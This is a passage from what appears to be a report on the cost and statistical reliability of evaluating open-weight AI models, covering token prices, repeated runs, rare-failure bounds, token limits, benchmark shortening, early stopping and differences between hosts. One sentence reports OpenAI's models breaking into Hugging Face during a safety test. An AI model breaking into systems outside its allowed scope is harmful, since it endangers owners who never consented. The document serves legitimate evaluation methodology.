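Ten long attacks by GLM-5.2 therefore cost less than half as much as one GAIA evaluation of an expensive closed model. For $460, an evaluator could rent the eight-B300 node from the previous section for only about five hours, and would have to process a billion tokens in that time to match the API's price.

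The averages are far below what hosts usually charge for newly written text, probably because most of the 100 million tokens are earlier steps that the agent rereads, which many hosts discount steeply if they have cached them. The estimates for the open models use their developers' advertised prices, but AISI did not use first-party hosts for these models and warns that real compute costs may vary. The difference could be large for DeepSeek V4-Pro, since a run would cost $50 instead of $1.19 if another host charged a flat 50 cents per million tokens with no discount for cached text.

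AISI also compared costs on its narrower cyber tasks, using only those that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These comparisons leave out tasks that only one model could solve reliably, which are probably harder and more expensive.

A cheap model saves much less when the task itself needs GPUs. If GLM-5.2 used as many tokens on MLE-Bench as o1-preview did, they would cost about $66 at the average price from the cyber range, compared with $2,800 for o1-preview. The A10 GPUs would still cost $2,700, nearly 98% of the total.

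### Cheap evaluations and falling prices

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that cost now keeps many outsiders from testing advanced agents, so those who can pay for evaluations produce the leaderboards.

The best counterexample is *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026), which tested whether an emotional story would sway models that were supposed to decide cases by fixed rules. In one case, a loan applicant with a credit score of 672, below the required 680, describes a housing crisis. The control version replaces the story with a neutral passage of similar length. Across loans, grade appeals and medical triage, the stories changed the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points on average.

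The main experiment made 16,564 calls to eight models and cost $5.35, which included repeating each prompt 20 times. Five of the models, including DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, were open-weight, and calls to these five cost $1.42 in total. Repeating all ten experiments in the paper, including checks on whether the wording of the instructions mattered, would cost about $65.

Chun and Elkins take this as proof that rigorous evaluation does not need a large compute budget, and they are right for short questions with short answers. Their calls averaged 568 tokens, and the whole main experiment used 9.4 million tokens. A single run on AISI's cyber range can use more than ten times as many. A university group can easily afford to study bias, refusals or consistency this way, but single-step prompts can't show how a model behaves over hundreds of steps.

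The falling price of AI is a second reason for optimism. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI research on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions, for about $59 (30 cents per question). Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 8 cents ($0.0004 per question).

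The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold after two years. It is also faster for mathematics than for games. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates a lower overall rate of five- to tenfold a year, which would still cut the cost of a $1,000 evaluation to $100–$200 within a year.

However, these studies measure the cost of reaching a given score. Someone who wants an AI to answer science questions can switch to the cheapest model that reaches it, but an evaluator who wants to find out whether Kimi K3 is dangerous has to run Kimi K3, even if a cheaper model does equally well on GPQA Diamond.

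The price of the models on sale at the time matters more to an evaluator. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) studied list prices for text and code models from January 2025 to July 2026. Adjusted for capability, prices fell by about 40% a year, much more slowly than in Epoch's study. Zhu's index covers models across the market, while Epoch follows the cheapest model at each capability level. The unadjusted average price per token rose by about 7% a year, so an evaluator who kept testing typical new models would have paid slightly more per token each year. The adjusted decline came entirely from newer models being more capable.

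After adjustment, Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task. This doesn't refute Epoch's result, because Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch found cheapest at some level.

Falling prices help evaluators with grading, because they can use the cheapest model that agrees well with human experts. On PaperBench, grading with o3-mini cost $66 per paper, and that figure should fall much faster than the $400 spent on the agent under test.

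### Why the total bill can still rise

The cost of an evaluation depends on the price per token and the number of tokens used, so it can rise even when the price per token falls. Reasoning models use many more tokens because they write out long chains of thought before answering. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports what the testing firm Artificial Analysis spent on seven benchmarks in early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced about 5.5 million tokens and cost $109 to test. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, produced more than 44 million and cost $2,767. The same tests cost about 25 times as much for o1 because it produced about eight times as many tokens, at roughly three times the cost per token produced.

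Both of those models are closed, but open-weight models such as Kimi K3 now work the same way. Hosts charge for the reasoning even when the evaluator needs only the final line.

Tests are also getting longer. Once most models score near the top of a benchmark, evaluators need harder tasks that take more steps to tell them apart. AISI's published results on narrow cyber tasks come from 70 tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, for a maximum of 875 million tokens. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per task, for a maximum of 4.8 billion. At GLM-5.2's average price on the cyber range, the maximum cost rises from about $400 to $2,200. Few models will use the full allowance on every task, but an evaluator has to budget for it.

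Mistakes also cost more when each run is expensive. HAL's researchers spent about $1,000 testing agents on TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, before they discovered that the official scaffold included examples from the test itself. They had to throw out all those results, whereas a similar mistake in the $5.35 experiment would have wasted at most $5.35.

### Staff, expert graders and private test material

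API bills exclude the labor of designing, running and checking a test. Even at a modest $4,000 a month each, the three staff needed to repeat AI4Math would cost between $36,000 and $48,000 over three to four months, more than 120 times what the team spent on compute. The $5.35 figure excludes the time Chun and Elkins spent writing their scenarios and independently checking every correct answer. When they later added immigration cases, they needed a manual legal review to make sure that an applicant's story should not affect the decision.

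Agent tests take more engineering. Kapoor and colleagues say that setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week, and that their shared harness cut this to hours. Even then, a bug in the software they used to log costs took months to resolve. An outside group can now use the harness for free, which may save it more than a discount on tokens would.

Expert graders are expensive because their work grows with the number of attempts. If a specialist took two minutes to check each of PaperBench's 8,316 criteria, grading one model would take 277 hours, or about seven working weeks. This is why benchmark designers use model graders, although people still have to check a sample of their judgements. Comparing a model with human experts adds to the cost. METR's human baseline for RE-Bench took 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each, or up to 568 hours of skilled work, but later evaluators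 can reuse it without paying for a new one.

Private test material can cost more than everything else combined. A benchmark loses its value once its answers are public, because developers may train on them, deliberately or not. In cybersecurity, the most convincing test is whether a model can find and exploit a serious flaw that nobody has published. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that a client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, to build such a test. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said the company would have to buy information about unpublished flaws, and that each can cost $50,000 to $100,000. EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A benchmark needs more than one flaw, and at the lower price each costs as much as 1,087 runs of GLM-5.2 on AISI's cyber range.

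According to Canal, one leading AI company dismissed the problem and suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws. That would save money but endanger real systems whose owners had not agreed to take part. The week before the Axios article appeared, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

An evaluator who buys an unpublished flaw also has to keep it secret. Every prompt sent to a hosted API passes through the host's machines, so the evaluator must either trust the host with information worth at least $50,000 or rent enough GPUs to run the model privately.

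## What a small budget does to the strength of a result

An evaluator who can't afford the full test can run fewer attempts at each task, allow fewer tokens per attempt, or drop some of the tasks. Fewer attempts make the score noisier, so it may come out too high or too low. A tight token limit usually lowers the score. Dropping tasks can raise or lower it, depending on which tasks are dropped.

### Fewer attempts

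Suppose a model succeeds with probability *p* and an evaluator runs *n* independent attempts. The measured success rate has a standard error of:

*standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)*

A measured success rate usually falls within two standard errors of the true rate. For a model that succeeds half the time, the standard error is 15.8 percentage points after 10 runs, 7.9 after 40 and 4.0 after 160, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. One GLM-5.2 run on AISI's cyber range cost $46. At that price, 10 runs would cost $460, 40 would cost $1,840 and 160 would cost $7,360.

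The formula treats every attempt as independent, but five attempts at each of 70 tasks are not worth 350 attempts at 350 different tasks. With *T* tasks and *k* attempts at each:

*variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ k) ÷ T*

More attempts shrink only the second term, which is why extra runs couldn't make up for the small number of questions in AI4Math.

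In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They tested three open-weight models on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds and two sampling settings, and repeated each of the 12 set-ups ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a set-up's lowest and highest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a gain of two or three points from a single run may be due to chance alone. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, an evaluator needs about nine full runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, and about 36 to have the same chance of detecting a one-point difference.

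Evaluators may still need repeated runs if they set the model's temperature to zero, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that this did not reduce noise. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next token, so every run should in theory be the same, but rounding and batching inside the inference engine still vary. The setting also changed the measured solve rate. DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, solved 31.4% of tasks in one scaffold at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

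Repeated runs also show how consistently a model solves the same tasks, which neither an average nor a single run can show. In the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a typical attempt, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% all five times. The lowest figure is more useful to a company that wants to rely on the model, and the highest to someone worried about misuse, because an attacker can try again.

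Few evaluators can pay to repeat an agent test many times. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent $40,000 to run each combination of model, scaffold and benchmark once. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that eight runs of each would cost about $320,000. The extra $280,000 would reduce the run-to-run noise in each average score by a factor of only about 2.8, the square root of eight.

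### Failures too rare to see

The standard error formula doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because it gives an error of zero. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that would still leave a reasonable chance of seeing no failures. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this drops to 5% when *p* is just under 1%. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. If the model fails once in 1,000 trials on average, 300 trials will show no failures 74% of the time.

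If a model completes *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 such trials. For short questions, 3,000 calls cost about $1 at the average price Chun and Elkins paid. But 3,000 runs of GLM-5.2 on the cyber range would cost $138,000, so for long agent tasks an outsider can rule out only fairly common failures.

Even 3,000 trials are few compared with actual use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries would happen 10,000 times in a billion. Three hundred rewordings of one question also aren't 300 independent trials. The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*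 (2026) found that even small changes to a prompt can alter the distribution of a model's outputs.

Both papers offer estimates that require less compute. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* measures how likely each query is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolates from the worst queries in a small set to the worst in a much larger one. With 1,000 queries, this method can forecast the worst case among 100,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* combines methods for steering a model with classical statistics for rare events. These techniques can reveal signs of a problem that a small sample would miss, but they are weaker grounds for declaring a model safe. For example, the forecasts in the first paper can be sensitive to the choice of evaluation set.

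### Smaller token budgets

An agent that reaches its token limit fails the task, even if it was one step from succeeding. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study done at AISI, examines how much this matters. The main experiment covered six closed models: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could keep submitting new answers. In five of the ten, it received feedback on whether each answer was right. When the text grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part and continued.

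The table shows how much the average score rose when the limit went from a typical published budget to a much larger one.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
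| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are less certain than they look. The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, and both gains varied widely between models. The scoring also gave credit for any correct answer a model submitted, even one it later replaced, so some of the gain comes from extra guesses. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback on whether answers were correct and 8.3 points without it.

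The small gains on the two software benchmarks were measured from published budgets that are already large, so they don't show that a small budget is enough. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens and reports that raising the limit to 10 million improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator who could afford only 1 million tokens per attempt would have missed that improvement. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, so a low limit there saves money and barely reduces measured performance.

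In cybersecurity, models could do considerably more than tests with low token limits showed. AISI ran ten closed models on 71 narrow cyber tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten were still improving at that limit. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI's published results for open-weight models on narrow tasks, described in the previous section, used a limit of 2.5 million tokens. On the 32-step cyber range, no model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

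A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that would take a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. In cybersecurity, the long tasks include complete attacks on a network, which could do the most harm. A low-budget test can give a reassuring score because it stopped the model before it reached the dangerous part.

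AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the estimated horizon of the leading models from about two hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed low limit makes progress look slower than it is. Over the past year, the growth trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

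There is less evidence about the effect of token limits on open-weight models, which AISI's experiments on those limits did not include. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested security agents on attack and defence. Success on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, rose with the budget, though unevenly. On a defensive benchmark whose results include Kimi K3, extra spending brought no meaningful improvement. Two benchmarks provide only weak evidence that low limits understate attacking ability more than defensive ability.

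An evaluator can learn whether a token limit is too low without running a separate test at each limit. One run with a high limit shows what would have happened at every lower limit, provided the evaluator records how many tokens the agent had used when it succeeded. If the success rate stops rising well before the limit, the limit was probably high enough for that set-up. If the rate is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound.

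An evaluator with a budget of 100 million tokens can make 40 attempts with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each, or two with a limit of 50 million each. The short attempts are better for comparing models on short tasks, but the long ones are better for finding out whether a model can carry out a long attack at all, because one success is enough to show that it can. On agent tasks, splitting the same tokens among many short attempts is a poor substitute for making a few long ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting them helped least in environments that keep their state from one step to the next.

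### Fewer tasks

The simplest way to shorten a benchmark is to pick questions at random. For a model that gets half the questions right, the score on a random sample of 100 would miss the true score by about four percentage points on average. More elaborate methods use earlier models' results to choose better questions.

Many of them rely on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams taken by people. In its basic form:

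*probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − aθ))*

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. *Position* (2025) notes that two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates if their mistakes fall on different questions.

Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used a version with several kinds of ability to shrink MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions. They first fitted the values of *a* and *b* to the results of models that had already taken the whole test. Next they grouped questions with similar values and kept one from each group, called an anchor. A new model answers only the anchors. From those answers the method estimates the model's ability, and from that its chance of getting each remaining question right. In the simplest version:

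*estimated score = λ × average on tested questions + (1 − λ) × average predicted for the others*

λ is the share of questions the model has answered. With 100 anchors it is 0.7%, so more than 99% of the weight falls on predictions. They were good predictions: the best variant came within about two points of the true MMLU score on average. A random sample would need some 400 questions to do as well on a model that gets half of them right.

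The method depends on the same questions being hard for a new model as for earlier ones. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and concluded that no compression ratio is safe everywhere. When new models are much better than the old ones, the advantage of carefully selecting questions may shrink, and random sampling can do about as well. Evaluators of newly released open-weight models often face this situation.

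Compute savings are also far smaller for agent benchmarks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that researchers cut the compute for fixed question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models, but by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 for agent benchmarks. Question sets have thousands of overlapping items, whereas an agent benchmark may have only 50 tasks. Each task is a long run that choosing fewer tasks can't shorten, and the results depend on the scaffold as well as the model. No general method exists for reducing the compute needed by benchmarks that train a model as part of the test.

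The agent figure comes from Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, which keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. A task that every agent solves, or none does, doesn't help rank them. In item response theory, the information a task gives about ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of solving it, and is highest when half of attempts succeed. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. Before it can be applied, someone has to run roughly five to ten agents on the full benchmark, so an evaluator with one model to test needs other people's task-by-task results.

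The number of tasks a comparison needs also depends on the benchmark and on the smallest difference that matters. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed public results with fewer tasks. For AppWorld, 15% of the tasks were enough, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, when any difference counted, even 95% of the tasks left more than a quarter of comparisons unresolved. With a threshold of ten points, 35% were enough.

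Methods that shorten benchmarks mostly preserve the order of models, but safety questions are often about absolute scores. Three models that cause harm in 1, 2 and 3 cases out of 10,000 rank the same as three that cause it in 10%, 20% and 30% of cases. In Ndzomga's tests, the rank correlation between short and full benchmarks stayed at 0.90 or higher with the best selection method, but the share of variation in scores that the short version predicted fell from 90% to as low as 54%. Ndzomga advises against using the filter for claims about absolute capability.

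The filter removes the tasks most relevant to rare harm. If one attempt in 1,000 fails, *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for a task with even odds, so a method that selects informative tasks will drop the rare-failure task. The filter also drops the hardest tasks, where a dangerous new ability would first appear. Ndzomga found that these tasks add noise to a ranking, so leaving them out makes sense when the goal is to rank models. A safety evaluator should use a short benchmark to decide which models deserve a closer look, then run the hard and high-risk tasks in full.

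### Stopping when the answer is clear

An evaluator can check the results as they arrive and stop once they are precise enough, instead of deciding in advance how much to cut. However, ordinary statistical methods aren't valid when used this way. Someone who compares two equally good models and checks five times for a difference at the usual 5% level has about a 14% chance of wrongly finding one.

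Sequential testing corrects for checking the results repeatedly. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from clinical trials. The evaluator runs both models on a first batch of questions, tests the difference in their scores against a stricter significance threshold than usual, and adds another batch if the result is unclear. With five planned checks, the threshold at each is about 1.6%, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. The evaluator can also stop when the two models are too close for the difference to matter, or when one model's score is precise enough.

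On results from 206 models that handle images and text, stopping the evaluation once the score was precise to within ±2.5 points eliminated 80% of the questions. Comparisons between models more than two points apart usually needed at least 60% fewer questions, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark.

Sequential testing is safe for comparing average scores if the samples are independent, the batches are large, and the evaluator fixes the number of checks beforehand. Newer "anytime-valid" methods, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reviews, let the evaluator check as often as they like. The version Arviv and colleagues used also assumes scores are roughly normally distributed, which is a bad assumption when failures are very rare.

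AISI's optstop, a free tool that works with its evaluation software Inspect, applies a similar idea to repeated attempts as well as to tasks. AISI's *Optimal stopping* and the accompanying paper, Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describe how it works:

1. The evaluator divides the test into groups, usually one for each model and type of task, and shuffles the tasks.
2. After each attempt, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that probably contains the model's true success rate on that task. Once the interval is narrow enough, it stops repeating the task.
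3. At regular points, it combines the tasks in a group to estimate the average, while allowing for some being harder than others. By default, it ends the group when the 97% interval is less than five percentage points wide.
4. It also stops if the interval has almost ceased to shrink, since more data would add little.
5. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the width of the interval by five before it checks, so the real width must be under one point.

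A group that never meets either rule runs to the end of its planned budget.

Pilditch tested optstop on three kinds of score (pass or fail, ratings, and continuous scores) at three levels of performance. Each of the nine tests had about 200 tasks with ten attempts at each. He ran every test in full, then worked out where optstop would have stopped it. Stopping there would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials and changed scores by at most 2.2 points on a 100-point scale.

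Those savings come from a generous design, and there is much less to cut from a test with 70 tasks and five attempts at each. The nine tests used closed models and ordinary question or writing benchmarks, with no long agent tasks. The intervals may also be too narrow. In a separate simulation of pass-or-fail scores, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

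For safety tests, rare successes are the bigger worry. The lowest success rate in the nine tests was about 5%, so none of them triggered the 1% safeguard, which Pilditch checked separately. Even when the safeguard works, an interval one percentage point wide, about what 300 trials with no successes would give, is too wide to distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. With continuous scores, optstop stopped after 54 to 142 trials, before it had tried all 200 tasks. That is fine for estimating an average, but if only one task would have exposed a dangerous ability, optstop could easily have skipped it.

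Optstop is therefore safest for estimating averages over many similar tasks in random order. An evaluator can first try it on results from finished tests, or in "shadow mode", where it reports what it would have saved but lets the test continue. Tasks where a single success matters should have a fixed number of attempts.

Early stopping lets an evaluator run fewer trials and use the saved tokens for longer ones. If it saved 57% of the 875 million tokens that AISI's narrow cyber tests can use, it would free about 500 million, enough for ten attempts at the hardest tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens each.

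## What changes when a hosting company runs the model

Downloaded weights stay the same between tests, but a hosting company decides how to run its copy of a model and when to change it. Serving fidelity is how closely a running copy behaves like the released weights when run as the developer specifies. When fidelity is low, an evaluator may mistake a fault in the host's setup for a property of the model.

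*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with research on closed models that also affect hosted copies of open ones. The "versioning problem" is that a provider can change what it serves under the same name. For example, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one test of recognising prime numbers shifted by up to 60% between March and June 2023. The "credit assignment problem" is that filters and hidden instructions prevent researchers from telling which part of the system produced an answer. Researchers with enough compute can avoid both problems by running open weights themselves.

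### Where the differences come from

Besides running the weights, a host arranges the conversation into the format the model expects (the prompt template), applies sampling settings, and extracts any tool calls (requests to run a program or a search) from the model's text. The table lists the main ways a hosted copy can differ from the original.

| Cause | What happens | What the evaluator can see |
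|---|---|---|
| Quantization | The host stores the weights with fewer bits | Only what the host discloses, sometimes in a label such as "FP8" or "Turbo" |
| Prompt template | The software formats the conversation wrongly | Nothing except worse answers |
| Tool-call parsing | The host misses a valid tool call or passes on a broken one | A failed step that looks like the model's mistake |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | The host ignores or overrides what the evaluator asked for | Usually nothing |
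| Context limit | The host accepts less text than the model can handle | A published limit or an error, unless the host cuts the text silently |
| Added filter | The host blocks a prompt or an answer | Sometimes an error, sometimes only an empty reply |
| Routing | A broker sends requests to several hosts | The host's name, if the broker gives it |
| Update | The host changes its software or the model | Only an announcement, or a shift in repeated tests |

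Small formatting faults can make a model perform much worse. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to get Kimi K2 to perform as well on the vLLM engine as it did on Moonshot's own API. On the same 4,000 requests, the model produced 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's API and 218 on vLLM.

The faults were in the software around the model, not in its weights. vLLM dropped a setting that adds a marker for the start of the model's reply, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. When an earlier message was empty, the template inserted a stray fragment of code. The parser also discarded any tool call whose label did not match Kimi's usual format. After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. An agent test run before the corrections would have made Kimi K2 look almost incapable of using tools.

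Many of the remaining failures were real errors by the model, which sometimes called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's API prevents this with an "Enforcer", which restricts the model's tool calls to the tools in the request. An evaluator who uses Moonshot's API as the standard is therefore comparing other hosts with the model weights plus the Enforcer.

Filters are easiest to deal with when an error message identifies them. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) gives an example from Microsoft's Azure service, which answered a prompt to the closed model o4-mini with an error that named its content policy. The researchers could record that the host, not the model, had refused. An evaluator can't tell the two apart if the filter returns an ordinary-looking refusal.

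OpenRouter, a broker that passes requests on to hosts, offers more than 15 hosts for Kimi K3 and can choose among them by price, speed or tool-calling accuracy, according to DeepInfra, itself a host. An evaluator who leaves the choice to OpenRouter may get one score for a mixture of different copies of the model, but can mostly avoid this by naming a single host, which OpenRouter allows.

### How much hosts differ

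In August 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared hosts that served OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It ran each host's copy 32 times on AIME 2025, a 30-problem mathematics competition, with reasoning set to "high". *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports the median scores from the first round and from an update on 20 August.

| Host | First round | 20 August |
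|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |

Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so Azure's median was four problems below the top. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning setting and treated every request as "medium". An evaluator who asked for high effort would have received medium effort without warning, and would have underestimated the model. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score.

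Most hosts did well, and Azure and Groq quickly caught up. But the corrections changed what customers got under the same model name. Someone who tested gpt-oss on Azure in early August and again at the end of the month could have wrongly credited the improvement to a new prompt or scaffold.

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted versions of the same model and found overall quality scores from 73.8 to 78.6 out of 100. The six versions labelled FP8 (8 bits per weight) or "Turbo" scored lower than the 13 labelled 16-bit, by an average of 5.5 points on a set of mathematics problems and 9 points on AIME 2025. Quick checks with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, showed no such gap, so an evaluator who checks a host with an easy test could miss the lower mathematics scores.

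The paper gives the largest AIME gap as 12.5 points in its introduction but 9.5 in its results table. The paper also treats a copy hosted by Cerebras as the 16-bit standard, although OpenAI released the weights at roughly 4 bits. The comparison is good evidence that hosted copies differ, but weak evidence that the number of bits causes the difference or that the Cerebras copy is the most faithful.

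A broader study, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), found that hosts also differ in ways unrelated to the quality of their answers. It used data on 29 hosts from the last quarter of 2025, collected by AI Ping, a service run by the researchers' employer. List prices stayed fairly close to the developers' own, while context limits, speed, supported settings and error handling varied more. A host may return the wrong status code or an empty error message, and a harness that doesn't check for these errors will score them as wrong answers or refusals.

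In the same study, routing requests among suitable hosts cut the cost of using Qwen3-32B by 37.8% compared with using the official service directly, which shows why evaluators are tempted to let a broker choose the host. Li and colleagues warn that the saving does not show the cheaper answers were equally good.

Moonshot has tested hosts of its models more systematically than most developers because so many users complained about tool calls. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the replies with those of the official API. It first measures whether the two call tools on the same requests:

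*precision = requests where both call a tool ÷ requests where the host calls a tool*

*recall = requests where both call a tool ÷ requests where the official API calls a tool*

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

The model's output is partly random, so even Moonshot's own API doesn't reach 100% when compared with itself. It averaged 76% for Kimi K2 Thinking, where Moonshot accepts anything above 73%, and 84% for the earlier K2 0905, where the threshold is 80%. In the results of 15 November 2025, two of 11 outside hosts fell short on K2 Thinking and two of 12 on K2 0905. The worst, Nebius, scored 50.6% on K2 0905 and called tools on 644 requests, about half as many as the official API. Chutes called tools too often on K2 Thinking, making 3,657 calls compared with the official API's 1,958. In an agent test, Nebius's copy would probably look too passive and Chutes's would waste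 much of its token budget.

The verifier also measures the share of tool calls with the correct format, which ranged from 83% to 100% for K2 Thinking and from 72% to 100% for K2 0905. DeepInfra scored 100% on K2 0905 but only 87% on K2 Thinking, so a host that does well with one model may do worse with another. A host may also get a perfect score only because, like Moonshot, it stops the model from writing invalid calls.

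Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades. But it has published half of the test requests along with its own API's replies, so others can check at least part of its work.

Moonshot AI's newer test, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, adds checks on sampling settings, images, long answers and software engineering. The company found that many of the poor benchmark scores users reported came from their own wrong sampling settings, and its API now enforces the correct ones in thinking mode. The test uses AIME 2025 to check long answers because short benchmarks can miss quantization damage and key-value cache faults.

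Running the whole set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. An evaluator checking a hosted API could run only the AIME part, which would use at most 94 million tokens at 32 attempts per problem and up to 98,304 tokens per attempt. At $5 per million tokens, that would cost at most about $470, which is affordable before a large evaluation but more than AI4Math's entire compute budget.

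Checks are most useful just after a release. Baseten, a host that used Moonshot's verifier while building its Kimi K3 service, says it is "all too common" to introduce bugs when preparing a model for launch day.

### Comparing a host's answers with the released weights

Two copies can get the same benchmark score while giving quite different answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) looks for such differences directly. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a reference copy of the released weights, collects many answers from each, and asks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The measure is called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

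*MMD² = average similarity within the host's answers + average similarity within the reference's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets*

One version compares two answers position by position to measure their similarity. If the host's copy and the reference copy behave identically, the host's answers resemble the reference's as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. If the host has changed the model, the two sets of answers are less similar and the result is higher.

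Chance will keep the result from being exactly zero, so the tester needs a threshold, which a permutation test provides. The tester pools all the answers, divides them at random into two groups, recalculates the measure, and repeats this many times. If the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

*AgentProv* (2026) applies a permutation test to tool choices instead of text. The test offers the model several tools that do the same job, usually four to six, and records which one it picks. Instructions added by the host will change the model's wording but may not change which tools it tends to pick, so the test should raise fewer false alarms.

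The rank-based test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one answer per prompt from the host. A reference copy of the model answers the same prompt several times, and the tester ranks the host's answer among the reference answers. If the host runs the same model in the same configuration, its answers should be spread evenly across the ranks over many prompts. A cluster near the top or bottom suggests a different model or configuration.

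*One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that *Model Equality Testing* found deviations from the reference weights in a third of the hosted Llama models it examined. But a deviation doesn't show whether the hosted model is more or less dangerous than the original, or whether the host intended the change. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that many tests compare a host with a single reference configuration, so an honest change of settings can look like a substituted model.

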